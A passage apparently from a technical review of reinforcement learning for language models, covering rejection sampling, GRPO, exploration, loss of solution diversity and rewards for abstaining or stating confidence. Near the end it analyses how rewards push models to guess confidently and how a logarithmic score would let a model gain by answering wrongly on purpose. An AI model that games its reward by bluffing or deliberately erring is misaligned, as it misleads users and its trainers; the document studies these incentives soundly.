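The write-up concludes that developers should always use the harshest possible filter, but one run per condition is far too little evidence for that. The scores came from a heuristic, and both runs lasted 500 steps, so the run with more examples probably repeated each correct solution fewer times. In the same series of experiments, training on all correct solutions, including those to easy problems, lowered the score by 2 points, so correctness was evidently not the only thing that mattered.

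Results from the larger studies mostly support keeping wrong answers. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 48,000 solutions, 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong, and fine-tuned several models on each set. On mathematics, training only on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Adding wrong solutions to correct ones also helped, though the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 correct solutions scored 20.4%, and adding five wrong solutions for each correct one raised that to 26.4%.

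Smaller comparisons gave similar results. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that 50 incorrect solutions taught a model to reason roughly as well as 50 correct ones did. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could be better training material than correct solutions written by people. *Hint Tuning* (2026) suggests one reason. Its filter kept 421 of 1,000 solutions and disproportionately removed long attempts at hard problems, from which a model may learn to persist.

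Who wrote the wrong answers may explain the conflict. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, another model wrote them, and the models in training had not yet learned its habit of working through a problem at length. A solution can demonstrate that habit even if it contains an arithmetic slip. A model can't learn a new habit from its own near misses. If it imitated all its own answers in the proportions in which it gives them, on average it would not change. In self-training, the model therefore learns only from the filtering, and keeping failures weakens that effect. In the small experiment, about 2,300 of the 5,500 kept solutions were failures. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies compares a model's own near misses with those of a stronger model.

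For self-training, keeping only correct answers is the safer choice. Near misses may be more useful to a method that trains the model to make wrong answers less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers when both are used as negative examples.

### Why a wrong answer in the kept set does more harm

A verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% rejects nine wrong answers for every one it passes. GRPO trains the model to make those nine less likely, but rejection sampling discards them, which leaves nothing in the training set to counteract the wrong answer that passed.

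In a single small update the difference is slight, because raising the probability of the kept answers lowers that of all the others anyway. The difference grows when the model trains on the same kept set many times, since imitation moves the policy towards the mix of answers in that set and no further. With the earlier verifier, whose error rates are 10% and 20%, and a policy that is right 25% of the time, about 73% of the kept answers are right. A policy that imitated them perfectly would therefore also be right about 73% of the time. Under GRPO, according to the theory of Rad and colleagues, the success rate would keep rising towards 100%.

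The same arithmetic applies when a designer deliberately keeps near misses. If 20% of a model's answers are right and 40% are near misses, and each near miss gets half the weight of a right answer, the model is trained to imitate an equal mix of the two. If a policy-gradient method uses the same partial credit as a reward, always answering correctly still gets the highest reward, although training might take a long time to reach that point.

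If the verifier's errors are random, a second round of sampling raises the share of right answers in the kept set from 73% to about 96%. If the same wrong answers pass every time, the share stays at 73% no matter how many rounds follow, and GRPO would reinforce those answers too. Such persistent errors are a particular danger when a model filters its own answers. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that using one model as both writer and judge may amplify its biases.

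Rejection sampling at least makes such errors easier to find, because the kept set exists before training starts. Developers can run a stricter check on only the passing answers, which takes much less work than checking everything. Lambert also suggests training a second model on answers chosen at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the filtered set doesn't perform better than this one, the scores have added nothing useful.

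## Keeping the model exploring under pass/fail rewards

With GRPO, a policy learns from a prompt only when some answers in the group pass and others fail. On the hardest prompts no answer passes, so the policy learns nothing from them. On easier prompts, several solutions may pass and all earn the same reward, so the policy can end up producing only one of them.

### How often a group teaches nothing

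Suppose each of the n answers in a group passes with probability p, independently of the others. They all pass with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate p | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 2.8% | about 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
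| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A success rate of 95% gives the same figures as 5%, but losing those groups does little harm because the policy has almost nothing left to learn from the prompt. The loss is serious at low success rates. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 1%, the policy writes about 108 answers for every group it can learn from. At 0.1%, it writes about 1,000. If training visits a prompt with a 0.1% success rate ten times and the rate stays the same, there is an 85% chance that no answer passes.

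If p is zero, more sampling can't help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) warn that reinforcement learning on final results does nothing for a model that never succeeds, and OpenAI gives the same warning to developers who fine-tune its models this way. Such a model can improve on the task only through what it learns from other prompts.

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) examines which problems a model gets better at during training. Noukhovitch trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on mathematics and tested it on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME. He called a question hard if the model had failed it in all 32 attempts before reinforcement learning, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The starting success rates were 0% on hard questions, 3.8% on medium and 22.7% on easy. The average score rose, but most of the gain came from easy questions that the model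 had sometimes solved before training and usually solved afterward. Most of the hard questions still had no correct answer in 32 attempts after training. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect and proposes a training method called Never Give Up for the hard problems.

The effect is consistent with how GRPO weights prompts. When groups are large, a prompt with success rate p gets a weight of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.42 at a success rate of 22.7%, 0.19 at 3.8% and 0 at zero. The model wasn't trained on the AIME questions, which were used only for testing, but it probably learned little from training problems of similar difficulty. A model with a true success rate of up to 9% could also plausibly fail a question 32 times in a row, so it may have been able to solve a few of the hard questions occasionally from the start.

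### Getting a signal from hard prompts

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose answers all pass or all fail. NVIDIA describes this as a way to reduce noise in the updates. The answers to these prompts all have an advantage of zero, so keeping them wouldn't change the direction of the update, but averaging over them would make it smaller. If 40 of 64 prompts are like this and the algorithm averages over all 64, the update is only 38% as large as the average over the other 24. That percentage changes from step to step.

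*F-GRPO*, by Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), compares DAPO and GRPO on mathematics with three models. DAPO's pass@1 was 1.3 to 5.2 points higher with all three. Its pass@256 was about 5 points higher with the two Qwen models but 5.7 points lower with the Llama model. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, so these differences may not come from the filtering.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented* (2025) replaces the prompts it filters out, so that every batch contains the same number of useful groups. This method scored 10 points higher than plain GRPO on AIME. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it scored 4.2 points higher than filtering the prompts once before training. Filtering makes better use of the prompts that the policy sometimes solves. It doesn't help the policy learn the hardest prompts, because it removes them until the policy starts to solve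 them.

A designer can instead move samples from easy prompts to hard ones. For example, a batch might have 100 prompts, half with a success rate of 50% and half with 1%, and a budget of 1,600 answers. With 16 answers per prompt, about 50 easy prompts and 7 hard ones produce a useful group. With 4 answers per easy prompt and 28 per hard one, about 44 easy prompts and 12 hard ones do. The total number of useful groups barely changes, but the policy learns from 65% more of the hard prompts. This approach soon becomes impractical as prompts get harder, because at a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one pass.

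Hints can raise the success rate. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint to a problem when every answer in its group has failed. The hints that worked best named the knowledge needed to solve the problem without giving the answer or detailed steps. The model's own hints helped, and those from a stronger model helped more. Another method, POPE, gives the policy the beginning of a known solution and trains it to continue. On problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* reports that POPE reached a pass@1 of 37.8% and a pass@16 of 67.5%, compared with 31.0% and 63.8% for GRPO. POPE needs problems with known solutions, which can be expensive to obtain outside mathematics.

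The simplest fix may be to change the training set. Prakash and Buvanesh started with a task their model never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did methods that rewarded progress, assigned credit to individual steps or encouraged varied answers. Training began to work when they mixed in easier instances of the same task. These instances must use the same skill. A designer can often generate them for an artificial task but may not have them for a research problem.

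### Why a pass/fail reward does not protect other solutions

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers, of which only the first three pass. The starting model gives the five answers probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. Conditioning that model on passing produces the filtered model, which gives the first three answers probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. The filtered model has an average reward of 1, but so does a policy that always gives the first answer, and so does any other mix of the three passing answers. Average reward therefore can't distinguish between these policies.

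Developers can break the tie with a penalty of β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. Every passing answer has R = 1, so passing answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. In the five-answer case, this policy passes 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, it approaches the filtered model.

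A small penalty therefore looks ideal only if the policy can represent the filtered model. The table shows Dymetman's four candidate policies and their scores, calculated from his formula as the pass rate minus the penalty.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five answers | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20%, 44%, 36%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.965 | 0.931 |
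| Always the first answer | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Spread out | 19%, 41%, 33%, 3%, 4% | 0.93 | 0.908 | 0.886 |
| Concentrated | 5%, 5%, 88%, 1%, 1% | 0.98 | 0.919 | 0.858 |

For any positive β below about 0.28, the filtered model scores highest of the four. If the policy can only be the spread-out or the concentrated one, the spread-out policy scores higher at β = 0.1. Below about β = 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher, because its pass rate is 5 points higher and the penalty is too small to offset that.

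Dymetman argues that language models face this kind of choice. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorize a single correct answer, but to match the filtered model it has to get the proportions right at every point where solutions branch. He presents this as a prediction about what training tends to do, not a theorem.

He then tested the prediction on a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes three symbols, each a 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the last symbol equals the first. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model puts about half its probability on the other six passing sequences.

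The policy's limits can't explain all of this collapse. A policy that divides its answers between 000, 111 and 222 can also pass every time, and its penalty can be smaller than that of a policy that always writes 000. Keeping all three answers therefore scores higher on the objective, so the path that training took must have caused the loss of two. Dymetman also finds that a version of the policy that can represent the filtered model collapses when β is small. In this example, keeping variety also meant a low pass rate. The policy that covered the filtered model best, measured by forward KL divergence, passed only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the starting model.

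Even with no penalty, the updates affect passing answers differently. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 9% and by method C 1%. Suppose we treat each method as one answer with its own adjustable number. The average push on each number is the answer's probability times its advantage of 0.6, which gives 0.18 for A, 0.054 for B and 0.006 for C. An answer gains probability only if its push is above the probability-weighted average for all answers, which is about 0.059 if the failures are spread over many rare answers. Method A therefore gains probability while B and C lose some, although all three earn the same reward.

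### Does training add solutions or make old ones more reliable?

Yue and colleagues started the main debate about this in 2025, when they found that trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem but worse when both had many attempts. They argued that this happens because training concentrates the policy on solutions it could already find. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO with groups of eight raised its average pass@1 on mathematics from 10.9% to 37.3% but lowered pass@256 from 70.5% to 64.1%. On other kinds of tasks, pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 55.9%.

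One objection is that a starting model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning if it has enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Kruszewski and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because their models wrote proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step and a lucky final number can't pass. The GRPO-trained model was far ahead at pass@1, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. Guessing may exaggerate the loss on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME, but it can't explain the Lean result.

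Another objection is that most training runs are too short. Plyusov and colleagues cite several studies, including ProRL, arguing that longer or carefully scaled training can expand what a model can solve. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests this with problems that starting models almost never solve in 1,024 attempts. For each of its 181 problems, at least one of the models tested failed, and all of them failed on a core set of 41. Stronger reasoning models solve the problems reliably, but leading open models trained with reinforcement learning did poorly, including the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model. This is evidence against a large expansion in what these open models can solve, though a benchmark of such hard problems could miss a smaller one.

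*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gains from training into finishing answers within the length limit, solving problems more reliably and solving problems that were previously out of range, and finds that the last is rare. Gains are hardest to classify on problems that the starting model never solved but where some of its answers hit the length limit. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain for most training recipes, and about a third for recipes held back by the length limit. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that the trained models solved. The paper still counts these problems as finishing and reliability, which is debatable, but in 56 of the 57 such cases checked, the starting model had written the decisive step in another attempt.

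The same paper compared successful solutions by trained models with failed ones by their starting models, using a language model to look for steps that appeared in only one solution of each pair. An author checked a random sample of 50 pairs and confirmed ten new steps by the trained models. Nine of the ten also appeared in other samples from the starting models. Ten steps are few, but the result agrees with the larger check.

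Counts of problems that a model solves only after training can mislead because of how researchers select the problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined eight problems that neither a starting model nor its trained version solved in 16 attempts each. A variant called RL-REPLACE had solved each of them at least once, with a success rate of 9.4%, but the rate fell to 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 samples. Some of the initial success was luck, because they had chosen the problems for the variant's success on them. Because of this selection, the paper does not count the problems as beyond the trained model's reach.

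Most of this evidence suggests that ordinary training on pass/fail rewards makes existing solutions more reliable and seldom adds new ones. Greater reliability can still matter a great deal. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts have only a 2.5% chance of including a solution, so the model's existing ability is of little use to most users. Solutions lost in training matter much more to someone who can check many attempts, as in theorem proving, than to someone who reads only one answer.

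### Paying more for solutions the policy has nearly lost

Kruszewski and colleagues train the policy to match the filtered model directly. Their method, α-DPG, compares the filtered model's probability for an answer, p(y), with the policy's current probability, π(y), and pays

(p(y) / π(y))^(1 − α) − 1

The setting α ranges from 0 (forward KL divergence), which favours covering every solution, to 1 (reverse KL divergence), which favours a high pass rate. A failing answer always gets −1 because the filtered model assigns it zero probability. The table applies the formula to the three methods after a policy has drifted towards method A.

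| Answer | Filtered model | Current policy | Reward at α = 0.25 | Reward at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 75% | 90% | −0.13 | about 0 |
| Method B | 22.5% | 7.5% | +1.28 | about 0 |
| Method C | 2.5% | 0.25% | +4.62 | about 0 |
| Any failure | 0% | 2.25% | −1 | −1 |

Near α = 1 this is an ordinary pass/fail reward with values of 0 and −1. At α = 0.25, a passing answer gets a higher reward the further its probability under the policy has fallen below its probability under the starting model. The verifier still returns only pass or fail, and the extra reward levels come from that comparison. But the policy has to sample method C before it can be rewarded for it, so this approach can't bring back a solution that has disappeared completely.

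The team trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model on about 10,000 problems in Lean and tested it on 200 others. They capped rewards at 10 because small values of α are unstable without a limit. At α = 0.25, the method had the highest pass@256 of those compared, and its pass@1 was well above the starting model's. At α = 0.999, it generally did better than GRPO across the range of attempts.

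After GRPO training, the model solved many medium and hard problems at least 80% of the time, but others became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α-DPG at α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable, though fewer reached the 80% mark. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO-trained model produced 16 identical proofs. These results come from one model and one task. GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), a much simpler change, also left only three problems unsolvable, but its pass@k was lower than that of α-DPG at α = 0.25.

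### Giving less weight to prompts the policy mostly solves

Plyusov and colleagues start from the limited number of answers in a group. If the policy uses a rare solution with probability r and passes with probability p overall, the chance that a group of n answers produces an update without containing that solution is

(1 − r)ⁿ − (p − r)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no answer uses the rare solution. The other two remove groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, since these produce no update. The result is the chance that a group produces an update without including the rare solution. For method C, with r = 1% and p = 40%, it is 47% with 2 answers, 91% with 8, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. The chance is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large ones because they usually include the rare solution. It is high for the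 groups of 8 to 16 that many developers use.

In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate group sizes the policy concentrated on a small share of the correct answers.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the group that passed. With γ = 0.5, a group with one pass in eight keeps 94% of its update, and a group with seven passes in eight keeps 35%. At this γ and with large groups, prompts with a success rate of about 33% get the most weight, instead of those at 50%. All the answers to a prompt get the same multiplier, so F-GRPO doesn't reward an unusual solution more than a common one. It mainly weakens the updates on prompts that the policy already solves most of the time.

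| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@1 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 18.0% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 17.7% | 61.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
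| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 60.0% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

The dip at groups of eight matches the formula. F-GRPO recovers most of the loss and gets about the same pass@256 as GRPO with groups of 32, using a quarter of the samples. On mathematics, however, lowering the learning rate accounts for 5.1 points of its 6.2-point gain in pass@256. The weighting has a clearer advantage on other tasks, where the lower learning rate recovers only 2 of 7.4 points. On mathematics, a KL penalty gives a higher pass@256 than F-GRPO but a lower pass@1.

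The gains also appeared with other models and algorithms. Plyusov and colleagues added the weighting to GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, and tested each with three models. Pass@256 on mathematics rose in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and pass@1 never fell.

A maze experiment suggests that losing rare solutions only partly explains why pass@k falls during training. Pass@k fell even though each maze had only one path that counted as correct. The policy had no alternative solutions to lose, so it must have been getting worse at some mazes while improving at others. F-GRPO helped here too, raising pass@256 from 67.3–76.9%, depending on group size, to 75.9–96.5%. Giving less weight to mazes the policy already solves probably helps it learn the rest.

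### Whether graded rewards avoid these problems

Graded rewards give the policy an update from many groups in which every attempt fails, since sixteen failures can have sixteen different scores. But that update may not bring the policy any closer to a pass. Li and colleagues found that partial credit barely changed the probability of a correct program when every program in the group had failed. The progress reward that Prakash and Buvanesh tried on their unsolved task didn't get training started either. Easier problems have the advantage that the policy can solve some of them and learn from complete solutions.

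Whether graded rewards preserve variety depends on how they score the best answers. If the reward is the share of tests passed, every fully correct program earns 1, so correct programs tie just as they do under pass/fail. In the programming comparison by Li and colleagues, pass@16 was also slightly lower with partial credit than with pass/fail.

If a single answer has the highest score, there is no tie, but Dymetman points out that the best policy without a penalty then gives that answer every time. Suppose a reward model scores the three passing answers in his example at 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96. The table shows each answer's share of the best policy's passing answers.

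| Penalty β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

Under a pass/fail reward, the shares would be 20%, 44% and 36% at every β. With the graded reward, a score difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise, eliminates two correct answers when the penalty is small.

Once every answer in a group passes, a pass/fail reward produces no update in GRPO, so training on that prompt stops reducing the variety of the policy's answers to it. A graded reward can keep reducing that variety, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so makes full-sized updates as long as the scores differ at all. To grade failures more finely while keeping different solutions, a designer can give every full pass the same reward. Tao and colleagues did this in one version of HERO with little loss in accuracy.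 Actively protecting rare solutions requires a reward or weighting that accounts for their rarity, as in α-DPG.

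## Deciding what a wrong answer and an "I don't know" should pay

A model that can't solve a problem may guess or say that it doesn't know. A pass/fail reward gives 0 for both a wrong guess and an "I don't know". Since a guess is sometimes right, training favours guessing. A designer can change this by penalising wrong answers, by giving some reward for "I don't know", or by rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately.

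### Why guessing pays, and the penalty that stops it

Under a 0/1 reward, a guess that is right with probability p earns p on average, and an abstention earns 0. Guessing a stranger's birthday earns only about 0.003, but that is still more than abstaining earns. Suppose a GRPO group of eight contains one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The update makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong guesses. If no guess is lucky, there is no update, so this reward never pushes the model towards abstaining.

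Now let a wrong answer cost λ. Answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is above zero only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the designer sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is exactly 75% sure then expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. (This t is a chance of being right, not a pass mark on a quality score like τ.)

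| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention gives the same incentive. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ turns one version into the other, so GRPO computes identical advantages from both.

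The penalty works as intended only if the verifier recognizes right answers. If it marks 10% of them wrong and passes no wrong ones, a model facing a penalty of 3 needs to be 83% sure before answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", because 0.83 × 0.9 is about 0.75. At t = 0.95, answering would never have the higher expected reward.

### The argument that benchmarks teach models to guess

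In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They trace some of these errors to pretraining, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these facts, but the researchers argue that developers tune models for benchmarks that reward guessing.

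Suppose two models know the answers to the same 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Under ordinary grading, they score 70 and 76 points. If each wrong answer also loses a point, they score 70 and 52.

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstentions. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding the threshold t and its penalty to the instructions of existing benchmarks, as some human exams do. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as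 2, but their formula gives 3.) If the instructions state t, one model can be the best at every threshold. If they don't, whether a cautious model or a bolder one scores best depends on the penalty.

The incentive clearly exists, but how much of models' guessing it explains is an empirical question that a survey of benchmarks can't settle, because a developer can train with one reward and report results on another.

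### How much models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question, according to tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

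The rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so it isn't an overall error rate. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a rate of 100%. One that answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on 15 and abstains on 35 has a rate of 30%, although it makes more errors. The models' rates also don't show which training reward caused them, because the models differ in their pretraining data, in the examples they learned to imitate and probably in much else.

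*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared twelve released models in pairs, where one model in each pair had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or fine-tuned on long reasoning. These reasoning models had higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks. But the models in a pair differ in more than the reward, and one of the benchmarks, HaluEval, asks which of two answers is factually correct, so a higher rate there reflects worse judgment rather than more guessing. When Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps.

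*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, a preliminary study that trained the same models with each reward. It used three models and two sets of factual questions, and graded every model with a penalty for errors, at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. In all six comparisons, the models trained with a 0/1 reward scored lower than those trained with a penalty, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-14B averaged −0.13 after 0/1 training and +0.03 after training with the penalty. The lead of the penalty-trained models is unsurprising because only their reward matched the grading, but the size of the gap confirms that the choice of reward changes behaviour.

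### How training can lose the penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so when a group contains only two reward values, the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. In a group of right and wrong answers, an error gets the same advantage whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In a group of one answer and one abstention, the answer gets an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so on average the update favours answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, however large the penalty. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

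This matters most to a designer who wants one model to follow whatever threshold the user requests. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier by drawing a random threshold for each question, stating it in the prompt and setting the penalty to match, but their model hallucinated at about the same rate at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure and found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training.

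Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate the update, because the penalty at t = 0.99 is 99. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one −9 at the start, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end, so the break-even confidence stays at 90%.

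With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 questions responded to the requested threshold t. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested in the prompt.

A large penalty for wrong answers can also stop a model from answering at all. Suppose a policy is right on 40% of questions but can't yet tell which ones. With a penalty of 3, answering gives an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the quickest way to improve is to abstain on everything. Every group then consists of eight abstentions with equal rewards, which give the policy no way to learn which questions it could have answered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports such a collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters,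 where the median probability of answering collapsed within ten training steps. The gradient from the reward was then exactly zero, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model had almost no effect either.

Some designers avoid large penalties by fixing the rewards at +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, as in the TruthRL method. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the break-even is then 50% confidence for every question. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the policy's success rate on the question, from +1 if every attempt fails, through 0 if half succeed, to −1 if all do. This widens the gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining on very easy and very hard questions, but the break-even is still 50%, where both earn 0 on average.

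### Twelve runs with a requested threshold

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each, to answer trivia questions or abstain at a threshold stated in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which has the same break-even as a penalty of t/(1 − t). Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the tests used 0.65 and 0.85. The four set-ups were:

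- A: the average for computing advantages came from groups of four answers, and each question always appeared with the same threshold;
- B: the same, with groups of eight;
- C: groups of eight, and each question appeared with all three thresholds;
- D: the same prompts as C, but a fixed t of 0.75 in the reward, whatever the prompt requested.

The table shows results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over the two test thresholds.

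| Method | Average score | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% |
| C | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Filter on the model's own confidence | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Separately trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | |

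All four kinds of training made the model more cautious. The differences between them are inconclusive, since each one changed sign from run to run. The largest, between C and D, was 0.036, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to +0.084. The requested threshold also had little effect on the models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in C and by 2.2 in D, where the reward did not depend on the requested threshold.

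Terven and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it can't explain this. They point out that the signal can also be lost when all eight samples are answers, because raising t then lowers every reward by the same amount and subtracting the mean cancels the change. Their reward also corresponds to RLEC with b fixed at 1, which He and colleagues found made it harder to learn different behaviour at different thresholds. Each of their runs used 504 questions, compared with RLEC's 30,000. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

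The selector did better than any of the twelve runs. In this setup, the original model always proposes an answer, and a second model, trained on 8,000 examples of the original model's right and wrong answers, estimates the chance that the answer is right. The system shows the answer only if this estimate exceeds t. The selector's lead over the filter was 0.018, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter but averaged −0.012, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

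### Paying for accurate confidence

A designer can also have the model state its confidence and let the user decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to do this with a method called RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²

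where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | −0.09 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.27 on average by stating 90% confidence and 0.36 by stating 60%. In general, the best confidence q to state is the true probability p, and the average reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

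That last property depends on the penalty being bounded. Suppose the squared error were replaced with the logarithmic score, which adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would lower that threshold but never to zero, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

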